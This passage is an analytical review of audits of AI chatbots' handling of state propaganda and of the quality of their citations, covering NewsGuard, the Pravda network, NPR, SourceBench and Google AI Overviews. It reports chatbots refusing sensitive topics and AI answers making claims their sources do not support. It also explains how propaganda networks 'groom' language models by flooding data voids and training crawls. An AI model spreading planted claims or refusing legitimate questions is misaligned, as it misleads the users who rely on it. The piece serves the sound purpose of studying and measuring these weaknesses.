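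The two audits found links to the Pravda network at fairly similar rates, but their rates of false answers differ almost sevenfold. Differences in the questions and scoring therefore probably explain more of that gap than how often Pravda pages appeared.

Alyukov and colleagues changed the opening of NewsGuard's question about Truth Social from "Why did" to "Did". They also left out malign prompts, which make up a third of NewsGuard's prompts. NewsGuard's audit of voice assistants gives enough detail to estimate how much malign prompts affect the results. ChatGPT's voice mode repeated false claims in 13 of 60 answers (22%), but in 50% of its answers to malign prompts. If each of the three prompt styles accounted for 20 prompts, malign prompts produced ten of the 13 failures, and the rate for the other two styles was 3 in 40, or 7.5%. The same calculation for Google's Gemini Live gives 12.5%.

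NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the malign prompts on the grounds that propagandists use chatbots this way. That is a good reason to test them, but a chatbot doesn't need an unreliable source to write a script for a false claim on request, and the person who requests it isn't misled. The 33% averages these answers with the rest, so it is a poor measure of how often chatbots rely on unreliable sources.

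Scoring probably matters less. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard mixed up answers that repeat a claim with answers that flag it as disinformation. This is only partly fair, because NewsGuard's published rule counts an answer that calls the claim misinformation as a debunk, though it counts an answer that repeats the claim and only warns readers to be careful as false. Among the answers with Pravda links that Alyukov and colleagues did not count as false, ten described "conflicting reports" and ten called the claim unverified. Counting all 20 as false would have raised the rate from 5% to about 10%. Answers without Pravda links could add more, but probably not enough to reach 33%.

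The later audit may also have been easier because, by late April, NewsGuard's debunks of some of the claims had been online for weeks and the chatbots could find them. NewsGuard gives this as one reason that repeating its audits gives different results. In its *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), chatbots failed to counter the network's claims 24% of the time, counting non-responses. The comparable figure in March was 52%, though NewsGuard may have asked about different claims.

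The 416 answers are also a smaller sample than they appear, because they cover only 13 questions and a chatbot usually gave much the same answer each time it was asked the same question. All 34 answers with Pravda links came from five of the 52 combinations of chatbot and question. Microsoft's Copilot gave 28 of the 34, including all eight of its answers to three of the questions. It linked to Pravda in 27% of its answers, compared with 8% for all the chatbots together.

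Repeating the questions did show how much answers vary by chance. ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok changed their verdict on a claim in only 3 to 4% of comparisons between runs, and Gemini in 17%. Answers to the same prompt varied far more in an audit of older chatbots by Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues (2024), up to 53% of the time. NewsGuard asked each prompt once, so some of its individual results could have differed on another try, though this should largely average out over 450 answers.

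Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers and never linked to Pravda. Only four answers in the audit used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Most of the false answers therefore had another source or none, and it is unclear whether blocking the Pravda network would have prevented them.

The 5% figure seems the better estimate for somebody who asked one of these four chatbots a neutral question about a rumour in spring 2025. People who already believe a rumour ask leading questions, so the rate was probably higher for them. How much higher is unclear, because NewsGuard published neither its full list of prompts nor separate rates for each style of prompt. NewsGuard also sells data that AI companies use as a safeguard against false claims. This doesn't make its results wrong, but it is another reason for its prompts to be public, as Alyukov and colleagues' are.

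### Grooming and data voids

NewsGuard took the Pravda links as evidence that grooming works. Alyukov and colleagues attribute them to data voids, where chatbots cite Pravda because they can find little else. They reason that successful grooming would produce Pravda links in answers to all kinds of questions, but the three general questions produced none. Every link came from a narrow question about something the mainstream press had barely covered.

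This would be a good test of whether the network had changed what the models learned in training. It is a weaker test of whether the network influences their searches. Suppose that there are $g$ reliable pages on a question and $b$ pages that repeat a false claim, and that a search engine picks among them at random. The share of bad pages in the results is then

$$\frac{b}{g+b}.$$

| Reliable pages | Share of bad results with 1 bad page | With 50 bad pages |
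|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 33% | 96% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 20% |

Real search engines rank pages and drop many duplicates, so mass copying would probably have less effect than this. The pattern should still be similar, because 50 bad pages outnumber the reliable ones only where reliable pages are few. Planted pages would therefore appear mostly in answers to obscure questions, which is what Alyukov and colleagues found. Their result is equally consistent with a data void that nobody intended and with one that propagandists exploited.

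A propagandist can also create a data void by inventing an event. In August 2025, NewsGuard asked chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had likened Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". According to Euronews (2025), the claim came from a fabricated report that imitated a Romanian news outlet and used AI-generated audio of Grosu's voice. Six chatbots repeated it as fact, and several linked to Pravda sites. Until a fact-checker notices such a claim, the only pages about it come from the people who invented it and those who copied them, because an honest newspaper has no reason to write about a remark that nobody made.

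Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone may create a data void on purpose, but doubt that this explains their results. They would expect an operation that targeted voids to concentrate on obscure topics, whereas the Pravda network copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not the Western press has covered the subject. This is a fair point about the network's strategy, but it doesn't show that the network is harmless. A network that copies everything will also copy invented stories, and its owners don't need to know which of them reliable sources haven't covered.

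Other researchers treat the two explanations as parts of one process. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, describes LLM grooming as an attempt to influence chatbots by targeting data voids. Lawfare, however, distinguishes deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems from cases in which a false story spreads so widely that chatbots pick it up as a side effect. The two differ in the propagandist's intent, which an auditor can't see in a chatbot's answer.

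A better test would be to remove the network's pages from a chatbot's search results and ask the same questions again. If the false answers disappeared, the network caused them. If the chatbot found the same story on the site Pravda had copied, the network added little. NewsGuard warns that blocking Pravda would still leave chatbots exposed to the original sources. Neither audit ran this test, so neither can show how much difference the network makes.

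Counting links can also understate the Pravda network's influence. In March 2025, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and the Finnish company CheckFirst found links to Pravda sites in Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes, the user-written corrections on X (*Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, 2025). A chatbot that took a Pravda claim from Wikipedia would cite Wikipedia, so the count would miss it. *SWARM* (2026), a dataset of search results in several languages, found that ordinary media that no blocklist would contain also amplify Russian narratives, which makes links to listed sites a poor measure of how far a narrative has spread.

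### Has the network entered training data?

The false answers of early 2025 probably came from web searches rather than training. One chatbot cited a Pravda article that was at most two weeks old when NewsGuard published its audit. Training data also probably contained few Pravda articles. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training text, and found only 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024. This is not conclusive, because companies also collect pages themselves.

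A year later, the archive held about 40,000, still a tiny number compared with the roughly two billion items in each monthly release. But as with state media in training data, the share of text on a narrow subject matters more than the share of the whole. DFRLab writes that this concentration of propaganda will almost certainly skew future answers on issues that matter to Russian foreign policy.

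Its own results don't support that much confidence. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, by giving it the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it could continue the text. It reproduced almost word for word a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. But it reproduced nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. Meta may have filtered those pages out of the training data, or the model may have been trained on them without memorising them.

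The model's training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the experiment could not test the Pravda network itself. There is good evidence that chatbots' searches pick up Pravda pages on obscure subjects, but no comparable evidence yet that the network has changed what models learn in training.

### Why NewsGuard's rate doubled in a year

NewsGuard also ran a regular audit, the *AI False Claims Monitor*, monthly at first and later quarterly. It tests each chatbot on ten false claims circulating at the time, using the same three styles of prompt as its audit of the Pravda network. NewsGuard (2025) reported that the rate of false answers rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025.

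Over the same period, refusals and other non-responses fell from 31% to zero. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains that AI companies had given chatbots access to the web and changed them to answer more prompts, which also made them more useful and accurate for some questions. A chatbot that rarely answers has few chances to be wrong, so it helps to look only at the answers it did give. In 2024, the share of those that were false was

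$$\frac{18}{100-31} \approx 26\%.$$

If the chatbots had answered the other 31% of prompts in 2024 and made mistakes at the same rate, that year's figure would have been 26% instead of 18%. Answering more prompts would then account for about 8 points of the 17-point increase.

But the refused questions were probably harder than the rest. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, chatbots used to cite the date their training data ended or decline to discuss sensitive topics. Questions about very recent or sensitive events are also the ones for which reliable sources are most likely to be scarce. If chatbots got 55% of such questions wrong once they started answering them, more answering would explain the entire rise:

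$$18 + 0.55 \times 31 \approx 35.$$

Whether the chatbots got worse depends on how bad a refusal is. If a refusal does a fraction $c$ of the harm of a false answer, the total harm per 100 prompts was $18 + 31c$ in 2024 and 35 in 2025, which are equal when $c$ is about 0.55. NewsGuard's false-claim rate treats refusals as harmless ($c = 0$), and rose from 18% to 35%. Its broader "fail rate" treats them as just as bad as false answers ($c = 1$), and fell from 49% to 35%. For a fabricated story about a war, a refusal seems much less than half as bad as a false answer, so the change was probably for the worse on these prompts. On ordinary questions, where chatbots with web access are more often right, the change may well have been for the better.

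The choice of months matters as well:

| Month | False | No answer | Debunked | False, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 38% | 51% |
| March 2025 | 31% | 11% | 58% | 35% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

The July 2024 figures come from MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation*. The other figures come from NewsGuard's announcement and its monthly reports, *December 2024 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), *March 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) and *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025).

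If NewsGuard had compared July 2024 with July 2025, it would have reported that the rate fell by a third. The rate was unusually low in August 2024, and it jumped by 15 percentage points between July and August 2025, far too quickly for a steady decline in quality to explain.

Ten claims a month is a small sample. If the rate of false answers varied between claims with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, say, the choice of claims alone would give each monthly average a standard error of

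$$\frac{25}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 8 \text{ points},$$

and the difference between two months one of about 11. A rise of 17 points would then not be very surprising even if the chatbots had stayed the same.

The news also affects how hard the claims are for chatbots. NewsGuard suggests that chatbots did better in July 2025 partly because there was less breaking news, whereas in June false stories had spread faster than fact-checks. According to its report for June, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots whether flight data showed that China had sent planes with military aid to Iran. A claim of this kind had first appeared six days earlier, and six of the chatbots repeated it as fact. The X accounts of Perplexity and Grok, which people often use for fact-checks, also wrongly confirmed it, and Perplexity's post referred to "multiple credible reports".

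NewsGuard noticed in July that chatbots seemed to treat how often a claim appears as a sign that it is true. Repetition also swayed models more than it should have in experiments by Schuster and colleagues. But NewsGuard's analysts inferred the pattern from chatbots' answers and could not see how the products worked, so it remains a plausible guess about deployed chatbots.

The rate has not kept rising since. NewsGuard reported a rate of "more than 28%" in its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026).

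### NPR's comparison with search engines

Chatbot error rates are hard to interpret without knowing how people would fare if they didn't use chatbots. In July 2026, NewsGuard and the US public broadcaster NPR compared chatbots with ordinary search engines, as described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*.

The researchers chose 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025, and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, so one question asked why Ukraine had bombed it. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude all 30 questions, with web access. Unlike NewsGuard's regular audits, this test used no malign prompts, which makes it more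 relevant to people who are looking for information.

NPR scored each answer with three yes-or-no questions:

- Does it begin with an accurate yes or no, or by directly challenging the false premise?
- Does it accurately analyse the premise or the sources at any point?
- Does it reach the right conclusion?

An answer counted as a debunk if it scored three yeses, a complete failure if it scored three noes, and "muddled" if it scored a mixture. On average, the chatbots debunked the narrative about three-quarters of the time. All six corrected the question about the monastery.

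Some answers in the muddled category would mislead many readers. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point, but it came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR counts muddled answers as failures, which seems right for this one, although the caveat would help readers who reached it.

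To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page of results repeated the false story uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines. This is encouraging, particularly because the standard is lenient towards search engines. A page with nine false links and one good one passes, although many people would click on a false one. The chatbots' answers and the search results linked to state-controlled or state-aligned media at broadly similar rates, so the chatbots probably did better more because of how they used their sources than because they avoided bad ones.

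The AI summaries that appear above search results debunked most of the narratives, but they failed completely more often than the search engines did. Google's AI Overviews debunked the false story most of the time, Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to do so most of the time, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing's result is based on fewer than 15 summaries, because it showed none for more than half of the 30 questions. NPR sent Microsoft questions on which Bing's summaries had failed, and Microsoft has since stopped showing summaries for them. This protects anyone who asks those exact questions, but it is little evidence of how Bing handles similar ones.

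Google objected that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that the questions were "rare" and unlike normal use. The first objection is partly fair where NPR counts muddled answers as failures, but weaker for the comparison with search engines, because that comparison excludes muddled answers. Google is probably right that few people ask these questions, which limits how many people see a false answer but doesn't change how likely someone who asks is to get one.

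Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in answers that failed to debunk a narrative than in answers that succeeded. These sources may have misled Claude. There may also have been little else to find on some subjects, so Claude cited more state media and had less material to correct the narrative.

### When reliable sources are scarce

According to NPR, a working paper by Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, finds that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are abundant and reliable ones are sparse. This supports the idea that data voids matter, but it doesn't rule out grooming, because propagandists can produce many of the questionable sources. NPR reports no figures from the paper, so it is unclear how large the effect is or how much each condition contributes.

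Wack and other researchers also found that a model may answer such questions much better once its training data includes fact-checking articles. If so, a fact-check could help even when the chatbot doesn't search for it.

In August 2026, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that several chatbots had given it misinformation about fake content and false claims circulating online, both before and after it had published fact-checks on them. The title of the first report from its AI benchmark, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, suggests that some answers improve quickly. When an answer improves soon after a fact-check appears, the chatbot probably lacked a good source before, although the company could also have changed the system in the meantime.

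Sometimes a chatbot gives no useful answer for reasons that have little to do with the supply of sources. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, August 2026) reports a NewsGuard audit in which seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false claims that favour China 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western chatbots. Refusals count as failures, and Lin and Blachez attribute most of the gap to Chinese chatbots declining to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. The 53% is therefore not the rate at which they repeated Chinese propaganda. A user who gets no answer still doesn't learn that the claim is false, but this is a problem of censorship rather than of trusting a bad source.

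### Rates in ordinary use

None of these percentages is the share of all chatbot answers that are false. The number of people who receive a false answer depends on how often they ask about such claims in the first place:

$$\text{false answers} = \text{questions asked} \times \text{share about such claims} \times \text{failure rate}.$$

The audits estimate only the last term. Suppose that one question in 1,000 concerned a false story like those in the NPR test, and that chatbots failed on a quarter of them. Such failures would make up only 0.025% of answers, but a service answering a billion questions a week would still produce 250,000 of them weekly. Nobody outside the companies knows the real share of questions about such stories, and it surely rises during a war or an election. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that the companies publish aggregated data on how people use their chatbots.

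Auditors also don't ask the way most people do. Alyukov and colleagues told the chatbots to answer yes or no, explain the answer and list their sources with web addresses. This makes scoring easier, but it may have prompted the chatbots to search more and to cite pages they would otherwise have left out. Ordinary users ask follow-up questions, mention a rumour in passing or paste in a screenshot. Many don't write in English. In NewsGuard's early 2025 audit in seven languages, the fail rate, including non-responses, ranged from 34% in French to 55% in Russian, with English at 43%, according to the Social Science Research Council.

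Like several of the experiments with false documents, these audits test only false claims, so a chatbot that denied everything would get a perfect score. Such a chatbot would also deny true reports of corruption or war crimes, which would help many propagandists. Companies have an incentive to make their chatbots more sceptical of the kind of claim that auditors test, and unless the audits also include true claims of that kind, they would not detect whether the chatbots had become too sceptical.

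Questions about ordinary news avoid this problem. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (Stanford HAI, 2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes an audit of how accurately six chatbots answered questions about emerging news. Accuracy differed substantially between regions, and the chatbots handled imperfect prompts poorly. The questions in such an audit are closer to what people ask when they want to know what happened, but they cover fewer of the planted stories that NewsGuard looks for, so neither kind of audit can replace the other.

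## Measurements of the sources that AI answers cite

Researchers who study citations measure how good the cited pages are and whether those pages support the AI's answer. An audit of false claims can only cover claims that somebody has already debunked, but citation researchers don't need to know the right answer, so they can use almost any question. This lets them cover thousands of ordinary searches that fact-checkers never look at. However, an answer can cite good pages that support it and still be wrong.

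### Ratings of cited websites

In the second half of 2025, Vykopal and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 (both in ChatGPT), Perplexity, and Qwen Chat, an assistant from the Chinese company Alibaba, on their 100 claims. They worded each claim in six ways, three as a fact-checker would and three as a believer would, which made 600 conversations per assistant. They used the public websites because companies may filter sources differently in the developer interface. They also paraphrased the claims to make the assistants less likely to find the fact-checks the claims came from.

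| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Perplexity | Qwen Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources per conversation | 14 | 20 | 6 | 8 |
| Citations to credible sites | 75.2% | 71.4% | 86.3% | 80.0% |
| Citations to non-credible sites | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Conversations that cite a disinformation site | 14% | 15% | 3.5% | 4% |
| Statements that the cited sources support | 82.8% | 84.5% | 86.0% | 74.1% |

The credible and non-credible shares don't add up to 100% because many sites, including social media platforms, have a middling rating.

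About one in 50 of GPT-5's rated citations went to a non-credible site. Because GPT-5 cited 20 sources in a typical conversation, 15% of its conversations included at least one disinformation site. Perplexity's share was lower, partly because it cited less than a third as many sources and partly because its sources were better on average.

The assistants cited non-credible sources most often on the war in Ukraine and climate change, and the highest rate was 4.6%, for GPT-4o on the war. The four assistants cited around 130 disinformation sources on that subject, roughly three-quarters of which had ties to Russian propaganda outlets such as the Pravda network. Credible sources supported only 53 to 67% of the assistants' statements about local claims, compared with 81 to 87% on health. Local topics often have little reliable coverage, but part of this gap may arise because many local news sites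 have no credibility rating.

The user's role changed GPT-4o's sources only slightly and Perplexity's hardly at all, and it made little difference to GPT-5 or Qwen. When the user believed the claim, the share of non-credible sources rose from 1.9% to 2.2% for GPT-5 and from 1.0% to 1.1% for Qwen. Each conversation consisted of one prompt, so the test didn't measure what happens when a believer argues with the assistant over several turns.

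GPT-5 switched automatically to extended reasoning before answering in 58 of its 600 conversations. In those 58, 85.8% of its rated citations went to credible sites and 0.4% to non-credible ones, compared with 69.8% and 2.2% in the rest. The claims that triggered reasoning may have had better sources available. But the credible share was higher with reasoning in all five topics, so the mix of topics can't explain the difference.

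Qwen Chat also has a weakness that isn't visible in averages. It rarely cited non-credible sites, but when an answer cited at least one, such sites supported around 60% of the answer's factual statements.

### Scoring individual pages

*SourceBench* scores each cited page rather than its domain. Its 100 questions come equally from five existing collections, which cover shopping, multi-step research, fact-checking, debates and questions from the forum Quora. It tests 12 systems: eight language models, Google's ordinary search, and three search tools for AI systems (Exa, Tavily and Gensee). The 12 systems returned 3,996 sources in total.

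A language model gives each page 1 to 5 points on eight criteria. Three concern its content:

- relevance to the question
- factual accuracy
- objectivity

The other five concern the page and its publisher:

- freshness
- openness about who owns the site
- a named author with credentials
- the site's reputation
- a clear layout without intrusive advertising

With $c_1$ to $c_3$ for the content scores and $p_1$ to $p_5$ for the others, the overall score is

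$$100 \times \frac{1.5\,(c_1+c_2+c_3) + (p_1+p_2+p_3+p_4+p_5)}{47.5}.$$

GPT-5 scored highest, at 89.1, followed by xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast at 83.4. The other ten systems, including Google's ordinary search at 79.9, scored between 78.3 and 81.8.

This score measures how useful a page is to someone checking an answer, which is broader than reliability. Factual accuracy makes up 16% of it. A page with demonstrably false content but full marks on everything else would score 87.4, more than the average source from any system except GPT-5. Such a page would usually lose points for tone or authorship too, but a high average doesn't rule out false sources. The accuracy criterion also partly measures presentation, since a page that gives no evidence or links for its claims gets 3 points even if they are all true.

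The ranking below the top two means little. Fourth and last place are about 0.16 points apart on the five-point scale. When two graduate students graded 45 pages by hand, the model's scores differed from theirs by an average of 0.37 to 0.91 points, depending on the criterion. The errors on new pages may be larger, because the examples used to instruct the model came from those same 45 pages. One of the paper's five authors works at the company that makes Gensee, which came third.

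The rankings of Perplexity and GPT-5 are nearly reversed between the two studies. In the test by Vykopal and colleagues, Perplexity had the highest share of credible sites and GPT-5 had the lowest. In *SourceBench*, GPT-5 had the best sources, while Perplexity ranked tenth of 12 and had the lowest score for objectivity. The studies used different questions and criteria, and perhaps different products, since *SourceBench* tested a version of Perplexity for developers. GPT-5 may also have reasoned more often in *SourceBench*. When it reasoned in the test by Vykopal and colleagues, its sources were about as credible as Perplexity's.

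A small experiment in *SourceBench* supports the idea that reasoning helps when search results are weak. The researchers connected two versions of a DeepSeek model, one with reasoning and one without, to Tavily and Gensee, the lowest- and highest-scoring of the search tools. On the scale used for this experiment, the sources cited by the model without reasoning scored 70.1 with Tavily and 76.0 with Gensee. The reasoning model reached 75.8 with Tavily because it searched again to fill gaps in the results. It scored 74.1 with Gensee, so combining reasoning with the better search tool gave no benefit over using either alone.

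### AI answers compared with search results

The quality of AI citations is easier to judge when compared with ordinary search results, which are mostly what users read if they don't read an AI answer. For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), Grossman, Liu and colleagues sent 11,500 queries to Google on 7 and 8 December 2025. They recorded the first page of ordinary results and any AI Overview above it, and put the same queries to Gemini 2.5 Flash with search switched on. Among the 5,000 queries that best represent real users, 51.5% produced an AI Overview.

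They compared each pair of source lists with the Jaccard similarity, the number of pages on both lists divided by the number on either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The average similarity between the lists of pages was 0.18 for AI Overviews and search results, 0.16 for Gemini and search results, and 0.11 for AI Overviews and Gemini. Each list had about nine pages, so a similarity of 0.18 means that an AI Overview and the search results below it typically had about three pages in common.

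Chance explains only some of this. When the researchers repeated a query on the same kind of device in the same place, the similarity was 0.66 for AI Overviews, 0.46 for Gemini and 0.78 for ordinary search. AI Overviews were also sensitive to tiny edits to the query, such as changing "what is" to "what's". A study that runs each query once therefore records only one of several possible sets of sources.

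AI answers that cite different sources from ordinary search don't necessarily cite worse ones. Google's search results resembled Microsoft Bing's (0.14) less than they resembled AI Overviews (0.23), on a measure that gives more weight to the top of each list. The top source came from one of the 1,000 most popular websites for 52.7% of queries in ordinary search, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. A less popular site may be a specialist society or a content farm, so popularity alone is weak evidence of accuracy. Both AI systems were less likely than ordinary search to cite government and educational institutions, but no more likely to cite sites with security threats.

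Some good sources are missing from AI answers because their publishers block AI crawlers. Sites that block Google's crawler Google-Extended keep their pages out of Gemini's training data and citations. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers that Gemini never cited, including Reuters, the BBC, NPR and the journal *Nature*, and all 21 block this crawler. AI Overviews are still allowed to use pages from sites that block it, but they also cited these sites less often. Publishers reasonably want to protect their work, but blocking crawlers may leave weaker sources as a larger share of the material models use to answer questions, as it may with training data.

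Grossman and colleagues also checked the credibility ratings of sources for questions about members of the US Congress and their closest rivals. Media Bias/Fact Check gives medium or low credibility ratings to 10.6% of the sources in ordinary search, 11.4% in AI Overviews and 15.0% in Gemini. The researchers call this concerning, but AI Overviews differs from ordinary search by less than one percentage point, and only about half of the sources had ratings. Gemini's result is more worrying, partly because it relied more on the fan site Fandom and on Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia.

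*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that AI Overviews cited more reliable sources, on average, than the links on the same results pages. The researchers ran 55,393 trending searches on Google from 13 March to 21 April 2026 and collected 7,583 AI Overviews. They scored domains from 0 to 1 using the combined ratings by Lin and colleagues, which give Reuters 1.0 and Facebook about 0.41. The cited sources averaged 0.732, and the links averaged 0.645.

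The two studies probably reached different results because they counted different links as search results. Grossman and colleagues compared AI Overviews with about nine ordinary results per page. Xu and colleagues counted about 41 links per page (308,407 links on 7,583 pages), and 41.4% of those led to social media and other sites where users post, compared with 14.2% of the AI Overviews' citations. The difference in topics seems to matter less. About half of the trending searches were about sport, but AI Overviews also did better on the political ones.

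AI Overviews are thus better sourced than all the links on a results page taken together, and about as well sourced as the main results. But this comparison leaves out the reader's judgment, because someone looking through the results can skip Facebook and click on Reuters, whereas an AI Overview comes with its sources already selected.

AI Overviews appeared for 64.7% of trending searches phrased as questions but only 9.5% of the others. In the December data, they appeared for 4.8% of searches that had been trending for less than five days and 12.7% of those trending longer. Grossman and colleagues suggest that Google may hold the feature back while reliable reports are scarce.

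### Support for the claims in AI Overviews

A credible source is of little use if it doesn't contain what the answer attributes to it. Xu and colleagues had a model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split each AI Overview into single factual claims, about 13 per answer, and compare each claim with the full text of all the cited pages except those on social media. It sorted 98,020 claims into five groups:

| Label | Share | Meaning |
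|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | A cited page directly supports the claim |
| Vague | 4.4% | A cited page supports it in broader terms |
| Ambiguous | 1.4% | The cited pages conflict |
| Incorrect | 2.7% | A cited page contradicts it |
| Omitted | 7.0% | No cited page supports it |

The last three groups make up 11.0% of the claims. In one "incorrect" case, an AI Overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but according to a page it cited, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

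Two people rechecked 100 of the model's labels and agreed with 98; the other two were too lenient. But the 11% probably overstates the problem. More than half of the claims labelled incorrect or omitted came from answers that also cited social media posts, which the researchers could not check. If all those posts supported the claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. For weather searches, forecast pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them, so correct temperatures looked unsupported, and only 48% of claims in the climate category passed. Health had the highest pass rate, at 94.8%.

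The credibility of an answer's sources had almost no relationship with whether they supported its claims (correlation 0.045). Citing more credible sources would therefore probably do little to reduce unsupported claims, though it would make the supported ones more likely to be true.

*The New York Times* asked Oumi, a startup that makes tools for building AI models, to test Google's AI Overviews with SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. According to The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of the newspaper's article, accuracy rose from 85% in October 2025 to 91% in February 2026, after Google moved the feature from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that the sources they cited did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

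Those last two figures need some care. In Oumi's own account, Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, gives 37% and 56% as shares of all answers, including wrong ones, to 158 questions that Oumi could assess in both rounds. Correct answers made up 89% of the first round and 94% of the second, so the shares of correct answers were

$$\frac{37}{89} \approx 42\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{56}{94} \approx 60\%.$$

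The rise of 19 points, measured on 158 questions, has a margin of error of about 11 points. Support almost certainly got worse on these questions, but how much worse is unclear. In the larger February sample of 1,609 answers, 842 of the 1,472 correct answers (57%) contained at least one unsupported claim, which agrees with the second figure.

#### Why the two studies differ

Much of the difference between "one claim in nine" and "more than half of correct answers" arises because the first is a share of claims and the second is a share of answers.

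| | Oumi | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Difficult factual questions | Trending searches |
| Date | February 2026 | March–April 2026 |
| Answers checked | 1,609 | 7,491 |
| Claims per answer | 3 | 13 |
| Evidence | The passages that the citations link to | Full text of the cited pages, except social media |
| Unsupported claims | 33% | 11% |
| Fully supported answers | 39% (correct ones only) | 42% |

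Measured by whole answers, the two results are close. As with false claims in *NewsBench*, longer answers have more chances to fail.

The rates per claim still differ by a factor of three. Part of the reason may be that Oumi judged whole sentences, while Xu and colleagues split sentences into single facts. If 11% of single facts lack support and a sentence contains three or four of them, the share of sentences with at least one unsupported fact would be

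$$1 - 0.89^3 \approx 30\% \quad\text{or}\quad 1 - 0.89^4 \approx 37\%,$$

assuming that the failures are independent. Oumi's 33% falls between the two.

This may be partly a coincidence, because other differences also matter. Google's citations often link to a specific passage, and Oumi checked claims only against that passage and the page's title and address, so support elsewhere on the page didn't count. Oumi also left out any answer with a citation that lacked such a passage, which helps to explain why it assessed only 1,609 answers. Its questions were also harder than trending searches, most of which concern sport or entertainment, for which there are usually many recent articles.

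Oumi's test is more realistic for a reader who follows a link and sees the highlighted passage, while the full-text test is better for checking whether the answer has support anywhere in its sources. Neither test shows whether an unsupported statement is false. Xu and colleagues did not measure truth, and Oumi's accuracy figure covers only the answer to the question, not the extra facts around it.

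#### Google's reply

Google called the Oumi study seriously flawed. According to The Star, a spokesperson objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't reflect what people search for. The second objection is fair because SimpleQA consists of questions that at least one AI model had already got wrong, as The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* explains. The error rate on ordinary searches is therefore probably below 9%.

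The objection also applies to the article's estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million. The estimate assumes that every search produces an AI Overview and is as hard as a SimpleQA question. If AI Overviews appeared on 51.5% of searches, as in the December sample of typical queries, the figure would be about 26 million. At the 13.7% rate for trending searches, it would be about 7 million. Easier questions would lower both figures.

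Google prefers its own corrected version of the test, which has about a quarter as many questions. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about 3%, so mistakes in the original are unlikely to have changed the accuracy figure much. Google's objections also don't explain why support declined, because the comparison used the same questions in both rounds.

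Surprisingly, accuracy and support moved in opposite directions. Gemini 3 may have learned more in training, and so add correct details that its sources don't mention. If so, its answers got better but became harder to check. Oumi's checker may also have made mistakes. A person reviewed its judgments on 25 correct answers and found few errors, but that is a small sample, and Oumi promotes the checker as an example of what its products can build.

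Some of the errors in Oumi's examples had little to do with bad sources. Google correctly linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame, whose site lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, but the AI Overview said there was no record of his induction. In other cases the sources were weak. The Bob Marley Museum opened in 1986, but an AI Overview gave the year as 1987, citing a Facebook post without a date, a vague travel blog, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. Facebook was the second most cited site in the test and Reddit the fourth. Facebook was cited in 7% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones, a difference too small to blame Facebook for many of the errors.

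### News and elections

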